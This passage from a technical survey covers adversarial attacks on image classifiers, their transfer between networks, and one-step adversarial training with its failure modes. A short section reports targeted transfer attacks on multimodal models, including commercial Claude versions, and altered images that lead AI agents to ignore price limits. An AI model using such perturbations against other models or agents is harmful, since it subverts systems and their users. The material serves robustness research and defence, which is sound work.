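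From these runs, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. The evidence supports this for their networks, but researchers later found networks on which PGD with a fixed step size and the usual loss performs badly.

### Momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed how the attack chooses its direction. BIM uses only the latest gradient, so it can settle at a poor local maximum that is peculiar to one network. Their momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g of past gradients:

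gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ controls how much of the earlier total remains. With μ = 0, the method is BIM, and with μ = 1, it adds up all the gradients so far. Suppose a pixel's normalised gradient entry is +0.002 at the first step and −0.001 at the second. BIM raises the pixel and then lowers it. With μ = 1, the total is still +0.001 after the second step, so MI-FGSM raises the pixel twice.

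The size of the gradient has no effect in BIM because the sign function removes it. In a running total, one very large gradient could outweigh all the others. MI-FGSM therefore divides each gradient by its ℓ1 norm before adding it. (The printed formula for the targeted version has the loss in the numerator where the gradient should be.)

### An automatic step size

PGD's result depends on the step size, which the experimenter has to choose. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) point out that a fixed step stays the same regardless of how many iterations remain or whether the loss is still rising. The loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so a large number of iterations doesn't show that an attack was strong.

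Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole box, and checks its progress at set points. With 100 iterations, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if either condition holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last check, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

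After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best image found so far. It explores the box with large steps early on, then refines the result with smaller ones. APGD also has its own form of momentum, which combines three quarters of the new move with a quarter of the previous one.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist max-norm attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD lowered accuracy more than the best of the six did on 32 of the networks. The average gain was small, with mean accuracy at 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest.

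Changing the loss made a larger difference. To avoid cross-entropy gradients that round to zero on very confident networks, Croce and Hein used the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max z_other) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the true class's logit, max z_other is the highest logit among the other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the DLR is −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the DLR at −0.5 but makes the cross-entropy loss too small to distinguish from zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. With the DLR loss, mean accuracy under APGD fell to 48.53%.

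AutoAttack combines four attacks so that a failure of one is less likely to go unnoticed:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss
- APGD with a targeted DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change, also aimed at nine classes
- Square Attack, a black-box search that may query the network 5,000 times per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers on defences. In all but two cases, it gave lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

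### When the sign stays

Iterative attacks follow the same rule as one-step attacks. They use the sign of the gradient under a max-norm budget and divide the gradient by its ℓ2 norm under an ℓ2 budget. Mądry and colleagues say that using the sign also makes the step size easier to choose. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) gives a single formula for PGD that covers both cases, and Dong and colleagues give an ℓ2 version of MI-FGSM.

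The APGD paper prints the algorithm with the raw gradient and explains separately in the text that attacks under the max norm use its sign, so a reader can easily miss this switch. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) treats the sign as one way to scale a gradient. This view leads naturally to attacks that replace the sign even under a max-norm budget, with mixed results for transfer.

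### One step against many

Three papers compare one-step and iterative attacks on undefended networks. The benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) and an older paper by Dong and colleagues used ten steps and ε = 16 grey levels. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also older, tested targeted attacks and searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image.

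| Source | Network | Goal | One-step success | Iterative success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Inception v3 | any wrong class | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| Dong and colleagues | Inception v4 | any wrong class | 61.0% | 99.9% |
| Dong and colleagues | Inception-ResNet v2 | any wrong class | 55.3% | 99.6% |
| Dong and colleagues | ResNet v2-152 | any wrong class | 72.9% | 98.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | any wrong class | 49.2% | 99.6% |
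| *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* | MNIST network | random target | 42% | 100% |
| *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* | CIFAR-10 network | random target | 51% | 100% |
| *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* | Inception v3 | random target | 2% | 99% |

The gap is widest for a targeted attack on ImageNet. FGSM can only move along one line from the original image, and that line rarely enters the region of one chosen class out of a thousand, so trying every ε doesn't help much. When FGSM succeeded, it needed a mean change of 0.064 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the iterative attack needed 0.01.

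The gap between FGSM and PGD can be small when ε is small, because the loss is then often close to linear across the box. Mądry and colleagues observed that FGSM finds images close to PGD's in such cases. A large ε can also leave PGD little room to improve on FGSM. Their undefended MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean digits to 6.4% after one step with ε = 0.3.

### Conflicting results on Inception v3

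Kurakin and colleagues reported 25.9% accuracy for Inception v3 under BIM, which conflicts with the 100% success rate that Dong and colleagues reported. Goyal and Chaudhari also reported a lower accuracy for this network under BIM, 2.5%, in *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack* (July 2026).

| | Kurakin and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Goyal and Chaudhari |
|---|---|---|---|
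| Images | all 50,000 validation images | 1,000 that all seven test networks classified correctly | 1,000 sampled from ImageNet |
| Accuracy before the attack | 78.3% | 100% | 95.8% |
| ε | 16 | 16 | not stated |
| Steps | 20 steps of 1 level | 10 steps of 1.6 levels | not stated |
| Result of FGSM | 36.7% accuracy (copy with 76.8% clean accuracy) | 72.3% success | 35.6% accuracy |
| Result of BIM | 25.9% accuracy | 100% success | 2.5% accuracy |

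The difference in counting cannot account for the gap. If BIM corrected none of the network's original mistakes, an accuracy of 25.9% means it succeeded on 67% of the images the network had classified correctly before the attack. Even if BIM corrected every original mistake, its success rate would be only 95%.

The step size doesn't explain it either. In a separate experiment, Dong and colleagues used steps of one grey level, as Kurakin and colleagues had, and increased the number of steps in proportion to ε. The iterative attack's success rate still quickly reached 100% as ε grew.

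The low success rate occurs with more than one set of weights. In a test on 1,000 images, Kurakin and colleagues found BIM error rates of 73% to 79% on four networks. The lowest rate was on Inception v4, for which Dong and colleagues reported 99.9% success. In the paper on printed photographs, a pre-trained Inception v3 still had 28.4% accuracy on 102 random images.

Goyal and Chaudhari's figure is weaker evidence because they give no budget for it, and their printed formula for BIM has no clipping. They describe their images as a random sample, yet the clean accuracy of 95.8% is far above the 78% that Kurakin and colleagues measured on the full validation set. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also reports 100% success for an untargeted iterative sign attack on Inception v3, with a mean change of about one grey level, but ε was chosen separately for each image.

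None of these papers explains the disagreement. The 25.9% is best treated as the result of one experiment, not as the accuracy Inception v3 can keep at ε = 16, because the same paper's least-likely-class attack reduced accuracy to 0.7%. A replication that reaches nearly 100% success with BIM therefore agrees with most of the published results.

### Transfer and how to measure it

In a transfer test, the experimenter makes adversarial images using a source network, often called the surrogate, and gives them unchanged to a target network whose weights and gradients the attack never uses. The test imitates an attacker who has only a substitute for the real system. Different networks often assign the same wrong class to an adversarial image, as the linear explanation would predict.

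Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer among two copies of Inception v3, a version with a different activation function, and Inception v4. They used two measures. The transfer rate covers only images that the source network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards, and gives the share of these that the target misclassifies. The error rate covers all 1,000 attacked images. The averages over the twelve pairs of different networks at ε = 16 are:

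| Attack | Transfer rate | Top-1 error rate on the target | Top-5 error rate on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54% | 51% | 26% |
| BIM | 39% | 46% | 17% |
| Iterative least likely class | 12% | 31% | 11% |

One-step images transferred best on all three measures, but FGSM's lead over BIM shrinks from 15 points to 5 when the top-1 count includes every image. The transfer rate may favour FGSM because FGSM fools the source network on fewer images, and those may be easier to attack on any network. The least-likely-class attack fooled its source network on at least 99% of images but had little effect on other networks. The error rate under that attack was 31%, not far above the roughly 22% that Inception v3 gets wrong without an attack.

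Transfer also increased with ε. Between ε = 8 and ε = 16, the number of images that fooled the source rose by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target rose by more than 20%. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's weights, but they did not test this.

### How momentum and several source networks changed the result

Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with momentum. Images made on Inception v3 with ε = 16 had these success rates on three other undefended networks:

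| Attack | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet v2-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| BIM | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

One-step images transferred better than BIM images in ten of the twelve pairs of undefended networks, and images made with momentum (MI-FGSM) transferred best in all twelve. Extra steps reduced BIM's success on other networks, while MI-FGSM's success stayed high. Momentum therefore removed most of the tradeoff between fooling the source network and fooling the target.

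Dong and colleagues found that successive perturbations point in more similar directions in MI-FGSM than in BIM, and argue that this consistency helps the attack avoid maxima specific to the source model. They also mention a simpler possible explanation, which is that momentum produces a larger change in ℓ2 size within the same ε, because pixels end up further from their original values when their changes reverse direction less often. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

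Attacking several source networks at once also reversed the ranking of FGSM and BIM, even without momentum. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the average and tested the images on a fourth. When Inception v3 was the held-out network, FGSM succeeded on 45.7% of images, BIM on 72.1% and MI-FGSM on 87.9%. BIM also beat FGSM on the other three held-out networks. The earlier advantage of one-step images thus depended on using a single source. Momentum attacks on groups of networks won both attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference.

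### Varied inputs and current classifiers

Varying the image while computing the gradient can also reduce overfitting. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. This favors changes that raise the loss across many arrangements of the pixels over changes that raise it for only one.

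Wang and colleagues tested this method and dozens of newer ones under common settings. They generated the adversarial images on ResNet-50, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. The targets included two vision transformers, ViT and Swin. Two of the strongest newer methods in their table are MEF, which searches for regions where the loss stays high under small further changes, and OPS, which computes gradients over many random transformations and perturbations.

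| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Input diversity with momentum | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

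The old ranking still holds when attacks are made on a single source network. FGSM transferred better than BIM to all seven other undefended networks in the benchmark, and MI-FGSM transferred better than both. The basic attacks rarely transferred from a convolutional network to ViT, but OPS succeeded on 90.6% of images. A low transfer rate for FGSM is therefore poor evidence that a transformer is safe from attacks made on other networks.

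These success rates count every misclassified image, including those that the target model misclassifies without an attack. This may be why FGSM appears to do better on VGG-16 than on the source model. The benchmark also fixes the number of steps but not the amount of computation, so methods that average many gradients at each step use far more backward passes.

Replacing the sign brought little benefit. MI-FGSM succeeded on 38.3% of images, averaged over the source network, seven other undefended networks and five defences. An attack that replaces the sign with the smoother tanh function reached 36.3%, and one that replaces it with adaptive step sizes reached 39.9%. Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks were no better than older ones, and blamed unfair comparisons in the original papers. By August 2026, momentum was so standard that *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced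 Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) built it into every attack it compared and dropped "MI" from their names.

Transfer can also be very weak. Goyal and Chaudhari tested images made on Inception v3 against Inception v2. Inception v2's accuracy was 85.5% on clean images, 88.2% on FGSM images and 83.9% on BIM images, so it did slightly better on the FGSM images than on the originals. They don't state ε, so these figures are hard to compare with the others.

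### Multimodal models

Recent transfer studies also attack multimodal models, which take an image and text and answer in words. These models have no fixed list of classes, so researchers need another definition of success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses a targeted test, in which the altered image is meant to make the model describe a different, chosen image. The model under attack captions the altered image and the chosen one, and GPT-4o rates how similar the captions are. A score above 0.5 counts as a success.

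That study tests 15 multimodal models with 1,000 pairs of images. It makes the altered images using three CLIP models, and every attack it compares runs 300 steps of MI-FGSM with ε = 16/255. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) instead uses 100 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255 and defines success differently for captioning, classification and questions about an image. These attacks still use the sign step, but to raise or lower a measure of similarity between images or texts instead of a classifier's loss. Their success rates are not comparable with the error rates of image classifiers, and are not always comparable with one another.

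Targeted transfer attacks can succeed against commercial models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so the later version was no harder to fool. Anthropic has since released newer models.

The success of these attacks also depends on the source models. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies altered images that lead AI agents to ignore price limits. Against GPT-4o, attacks made on one source model succeeded 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the model. Using both models raised the rate to 41%, and adding two more raised it only to 45%.

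The attack also worked best on image encoders similar to those it was made on. It succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52% on a larger CLIP variant, and 45% and 39% on two encoders from outside the CLIP family. These rounded, preliminary figures suggest that part of the attack's success against multimodal models comes from the widespread use of CLIP-like encoders, so results on one model may not carry over to another with a different encoder.

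## Models trained to resist the one-step attack

A classifier that makes few errors on FGSM images may be robust, or FGSM may have failed to find the images that would fool it. The attack tries only one altered version of each image, and the classifier may still get others within the same budget wrong. CIFAR-10 networks trained in *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) show that the test can mislead. One network classified 99.1% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 8 out of 255, but none of the images from a seven-step attack. Another classified only 55.8% of FGSM images correctly, but 46.4% of the seven-step images.

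Both networks went through one-step adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial images generated against its current weights. The only difference was that the second network's training attack started at a random point within the budget.

### Training on adversarial images

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on clean and FGSM images together by minimising

J̃(x, y) = αJ(x, y) + (1 − α)J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y)

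with α = 0.5, which gives the two kinds of image equal weight. The attack changes as the network learns, because it always uses the current weights. But the sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so each training step treats the perturbation as fixed and ignores how the attack will respond to the new weights. Perturbations with a usable derivative, such as the scaled gradient, improved accuracy on ordinary images much less.

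On MNIST with ε = 0.25, training a maxout network on FGSM images cut its error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its confidence in the remaining mistakes was still high, averaging 81.4%. Training on images with random noise added instead barely helped.

Error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. Four of five runs reached a clean error of 0.77% and the fifth reached 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%.

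For logistic regression, training only on FGSM images means minimising ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)), the loss after the attack. This resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. But in adversarial training the penalty is inside the loss, so it fades once the model classifies an image by a wide margin, while the weight decay penalty does not. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied ℓ1 weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network, a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong and kept the training error above 5%, although adversarial training worked well with an ε a hundred times as large.

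Kurakin and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions and weighted these at 0.3 relative to the clean ones. They used the one-step least-likely-class attack, "step l.l.", and drew ε at random for each image, because networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that value. Accuracy on one-step adversarial images at ε = 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to the 77.6% on clean images.

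Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points, whereas it had risen on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps a network that overfits a small dataset but can hurt one that still makes many errors on its training images.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM instead, the network did better on attacked images than on clean ones:

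| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step l.l. | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" calls the effect label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label with the same simple formula every time, so a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. The paper defines a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it did not. The effect disappeared with attacks that don't use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

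A model can leak labels and still be less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, so leaking can be easy to miss. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, at ε = 0.3. The attack caused many more errors than that, so overall accuracy still fell.

Testers can avoid the problem by computing the FGSM step from the network's predicted label. Using predicted labels in training helped very little. A network trained that way had 40.0% accuracy under ordinary FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 36.7% for an undefended network and 72.2% after step l.l. training. This is puzzling, because the true-label and predicted-label attacks produce identical images whenever the prediction is right. For training, Kurakin and colleagues recommend targeting the least likely class or a random one.

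In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) dispute this explanation. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with step l.l. (least-likely-class) images, which don't depend on the true label. The network still classified 95.2% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 16, compared with 92.3% of clean ones. Wang and Zhang saw the same effect after least-likely-class training, with 97.9% accuracy on FGSM images and 92.6% on clean ones.

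Na and colleagues argue that one-step training makes the loss surface more curved. In a smaller network, they measured the correlation between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at the FGSM image. The correlation was slightly negative for ε between about 1 and 3 grey levels, so moving further along the original direction would lower the loss. An attack that overshoots in this way would help the classifier even if the perturbation did not encode the label.

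This account better fits the networks trained without true labels, since they had no FGSM patterns to learn from. The support for it is incomplete, however, because the negative correlation covers only small budgets, while the 95.2% accuracy was at ε = 16. The FGSM test images were still made with true labels, but repeating the test with predicted labels would not distinguish the two explanations. Under both, the gain over clean accuracy should disappear, because a step that accidentally lowers the loss favours whichever label the attacker used, so a misclassified image would stay misclassified.

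### Gradient masking

Changing the label does not fix the test if the gradient itself is misleading. Kurakin and colleagues' step l.l. training gave almost no protection against repeated steps, as these accuracies at ε = 16 show:

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 after step l.l. training |
|---|---|---|
| Step l.l. | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

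Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain how training can produce this result. The ideal aim is to find weights θ that minimise the highest loss within the budget:

min over θ of the average of max L(x′, y), where ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

One-step training replaces that maximum with the loss at a single point, the one-step adversarial image. Training can make this loss small by keeping the loss low throughout the permitted box, which makes the classifier robust. It can also curve the loss sharply around each training image, so that the gradient there leads to a point where the loss is low. This gives the same low training loss, but it weakens the one-step attack without making the classifier robust.

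Several measurements on Kurakin and colleagues' trained network point to the second solution. On an ordinary Inception v3, step l.l. reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, but on the trained network it reached only 7%. (The paper says "within 19%" of the optimum, but its argument makes sense only if the figure is a ratio.) The average cosine similarity between one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Yet the trained network's gradient norm averaged 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network, so the loss surface had not simply become flat.

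Images made on other networks also fooled the trained network more often than images made on the trained network itself. Images made with its own gradients caused an error rate of 26.6%, while one-step images from four other networks caused error rates of 35.2% to 36.3%. An attacker who knows the weights should never do worse than one who doesn't. Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network had shown a smaller gap of the same kind, with 17.9% error on its own FGSM images and 19.6% on images from the undefended network.

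Tramèr and colleagues designed a one-step attack that first moves away from the distorted region. Their method, R+FGSM, spends part of the budget, α, on a random step and the rest on a gradient-sign step:

x′ = x + α · sign(r), where each entry of r is random normal noise

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y)), with the gradient computed at x′

With ε = 16 and α = 8, every pixel first moves up or down by eight grey levels at random, then by another eight in the direction of the gradient at the new point. The attack still needs only one gradient. On ImageNet, they tested the version that aims at the least likely class, R+Step-LL, and compared it with a two-step iterative attack. These are the error rates:

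| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 after step l.l. training |
|---|---|---|
| Step l.l. | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| R+Step-LL | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two iterative steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The random first step raised the error rate by 10 points on the ordinary network and by 38 on the network trained to resist the attack. On the resistant network, a random first step also worked better than a first step along the gradient, and this never happened on the ordinary network. A large jump in error after a random step is therefore a warning of masked gradients, and checking for it takes little compute. The absence of a jump is weaker evidence, because the attack still evaluates only one gradient.

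Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, uses fixed, previously trained networks to make some of the adversarial training images, so the network in training cannot weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradients. For Inception v3, this lowered the highest error under a set of transferred attacks from 40.8% to between 33.4% and 34.0%. The networks remained vulnerable to iterative attacks on their own weights. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, list a worst-case white-box accuracy of 1.3% for this defence and 1.5% for Kurakin and colleagues' original one. They also cut the ensemble-trained network's accuracy under transferred attacks from 66.6% to 47.1% by using adversarial images made with a network trained against iterative attacks.

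Na and colleagues generated the extra training images by running BIM on a network that had already undergone adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under BIM at ε = 4 from 9.2% to 33.4%, while accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 fell from 95.2% to 66.7%. Clean accuracy stayed at 92.3%. The drop in the FGSM score was a sign of improvement, since much of the earlier score came from a broken test.

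### Catastrophic overfitting

A network in one-step training can be robust for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then suddenly lose nearly all its robustness, with accuracy under PGD falling to 0% even on the training images. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They found that starting the attack from the unaltered image or using too large a step can trigger it, and that some learning-rate schedules and longer training make it more likely. They recommend a random start, and they check PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images so that training can stop when the collapse begins.

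A random start doesn't always prevent the collapse. Tramèr and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM images for 100 epochs. It classified more than 90% of such images correctly but only 18.0% of images from a 20-step PGD attack. Wang and Zhang's random start worked on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, but they saw masked gradients again when they trained with ε = 12 or 16.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that a random start helps a network recover from catastrophic overfitting within a few batches rather than avoid it. To test this, they removed the random start and switched to PGD training for a few batches whenever the overfitting appeared. Training still succeeded, which supports their view that recovery matters more than the random start.

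Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) proposed GradAlign, which penalises a network when its input gradients at neighbouring points differ in direction. If the gradients align, the loss is close to linear in that region and a one-step attack works well. The penalty addresses the cause of masking directly, but it makes training much slower.

### What changes during the collapse

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network trained at ε = 8/255 and tested it with FGSM at many step sizes. Its accuracy stayed high at ε = 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. When the step was taken in the opposite direction, accuracy stayed high at 2/255 and dropped at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network resists the attack only at certain distances from the image. Testing at a range of smaller ε values can therefore reveal a failure that a test at the training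 ε misses. Kurakin and colleagues had drawn ε at random to prevent the same kind of specialisation.

Teymourian and colleagues also propose an early-warning measure called PertAlign, the cosine similarity between the input gradient used to make an adversarial image and the input gradient at the resulting image. Training already computes nearly all of both gradients, so the extra computation is negligible. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

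Their training method, SORA, shortens the attack step when the loss surface curves. It estimates the step size α* from

α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v))

where v is a running average of p·g′/‖g‖₁. Here g is the gradient before the step, p is its sign and g′ is the gradient after the step. If the gradient doesn't change, v is 1 and the method takes the largest step, 2ε. If v falls to 0.5, the step is 0.04, or about 10 grey levels, and at v = 0 it is about 5. SORA then draws a separate step for each pixel value between zero and α*.

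SORA's advantage was largest on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. At ε = 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.5% with SORA, 1.9% with N-FGSM, which starts from stronger random noise, and 0.4% with plain FGSM training. A method that works on standard benchmarks can evidently collapse on other images. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, SORA led N-FGSM by only about three points, 18.6% to 15.5%.

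Teymourian and colleagues credit both the adaptive step size and the varied perturbations, but their test on PathMNIST mostly supports the step size. Removing the adaptive step lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draw for each pixel value lowered it only to 45.4%.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with their exponential moving average, a running average that favours recent values. During the collapse, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two successive checkpoints, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The PGD accuracy of the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

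Pan then tested networks at points on the straight line between the averaged and the current weights. After the collapse, moving along this line removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, but the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, so minimizing the loss does little to reverse the change. A weak iterative attack can also fail to reveal the lost robustness. After the collapse, accuracy under an attack with three steps of two grey levels rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD defeated the network.

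The proposed remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images drops by more than a set amount. Pan combined this with a training loss that keeps the outputs for clean and attacked images close. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none collapsed with them. The remedy does not work for the plain FGSM training in which Pan measured the drift, because the average drifts there too.

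### Current robust accuracy

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compare more than twenty training methods under the same conditions. Each method trains the same kind of network for 100 epochs, without extra data, in three separate runs. For CIFAR-10, the network is a ResNet-18 and the budget is 8/255. Some of the average results are:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
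|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| NuAT (penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs) | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but the comparison depends on which PGD result one uses. They list PGD both with and without weight averaging, yet say they applied averaging to every method, so the averaged version is the fairer reference. NuAT comes within half a point of it in less than half the training time. Pan's later method with weight resets effectively ties it at 50.45%.

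The table doesn't show how often each method collapses. For every run, the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest ten-step PGD accuracy on validation images, so plain FGSM's 37.3% comes from before any collapse. In Pan's own FGSM run, validation accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. A user who kept the final weights could end up with almost no robustness.

Choosing checkpoints by PGD accuracy can also select a network with masked gradients. ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 50.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give about these AutoAttack figures. If so, one of the three networks passed the PGD check with almost no real robustness.

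RobustBench, the most widely used public leaderboard, also ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, using the same attacker rules within each category but allowing any architecture and training procedure. Pan and Yao note that its leading entries are increasingly trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, and warn that this may make training and test images less distinct and the results too optimistic. A leaderboard score reflects the network's size and training data as well as the training method, so it can't be compared directly with the 50% that the best methods reach on a ResNet-18.

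## Checking that an attack works as it should

A classifier can also look robust because of a mistake in the attack's code. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that attacks very often fail only because researchers make a correctable error in applying them. Testing the code first makes sense because a bug there distorts every later comparison.

### Zero budget and pixel limits

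With ε = 0, accuracy under attack should equal clean accuracy. A difference of one or two images can come from rounding if the code undoes and then repeats the normalisation. A larger drop means something other than the perturbation is changing the images or the network. For example, clipping normalised MNIST images to between 0 and 1 alters black and white pixels even when ε is zero. If accuracy jumps to 100%, the program has probably left out of the total the images that the network misclassified before the attack.

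The next test uses a non-zero ε and compares each attacked image with its original, in pixel units, just before the image enters the network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every attacked value should stay in that range and differ from the original by at most ε, plus a rounding error of about 10⁻⁷. A larger change suggests that clipping is missing or the pixel scale is wrong.

The largest pixel change should equal ε, because FGSM moves each pixel by the full ε unless clipping reduces the change or the pixel's gradient is zero. If the largest change is only 0.077 when ε is 0.25, the code has probably added ε to normalised MNIST images.

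### The gradient against a direct estimate

A finite-difference estimate measures the slope of the loss without backpropagation. The tester moves one pixel up and down by a small amount h and computes

(J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where eᵢ is 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. In the three-pixel example, moving pixel 1 by h = 0.01 in each direction gives losses of 0.5050 and 0.5211. The estimate is −0.803, which matches the gradient entry from the formula.

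This test needs 64-bit arithmetic because dividing by a very small h magnifies rounding errors. A 32-bit loss near 1 has a rounding error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so with h = 10⁻⁶ the estimate can be off by several hundredths, which is larger than many gradient entries.

A few dozen pixels are enough to reveal most mistakes:

| Backpropagation compared with the estimate | Likely cause |
|---|---|
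| Opposite sign at every pixel | The code negates the loss in one place |
| Same ratio at every pixel | Normalisation or averaging over the batch; harmless for FGSM |
| A different ratio for each colour | Unequal standard deviations; harmless for FGSM but not for ℓ2 steps |
| Disagreement at a few pixels only | A ReLU switches on or off between the two points; try a smaller h |
| Disagreement that varies between runs | Dropout or other randomness |
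| Zero from backpropagation only | A layer that blocks the gradient, or numerical rounding |

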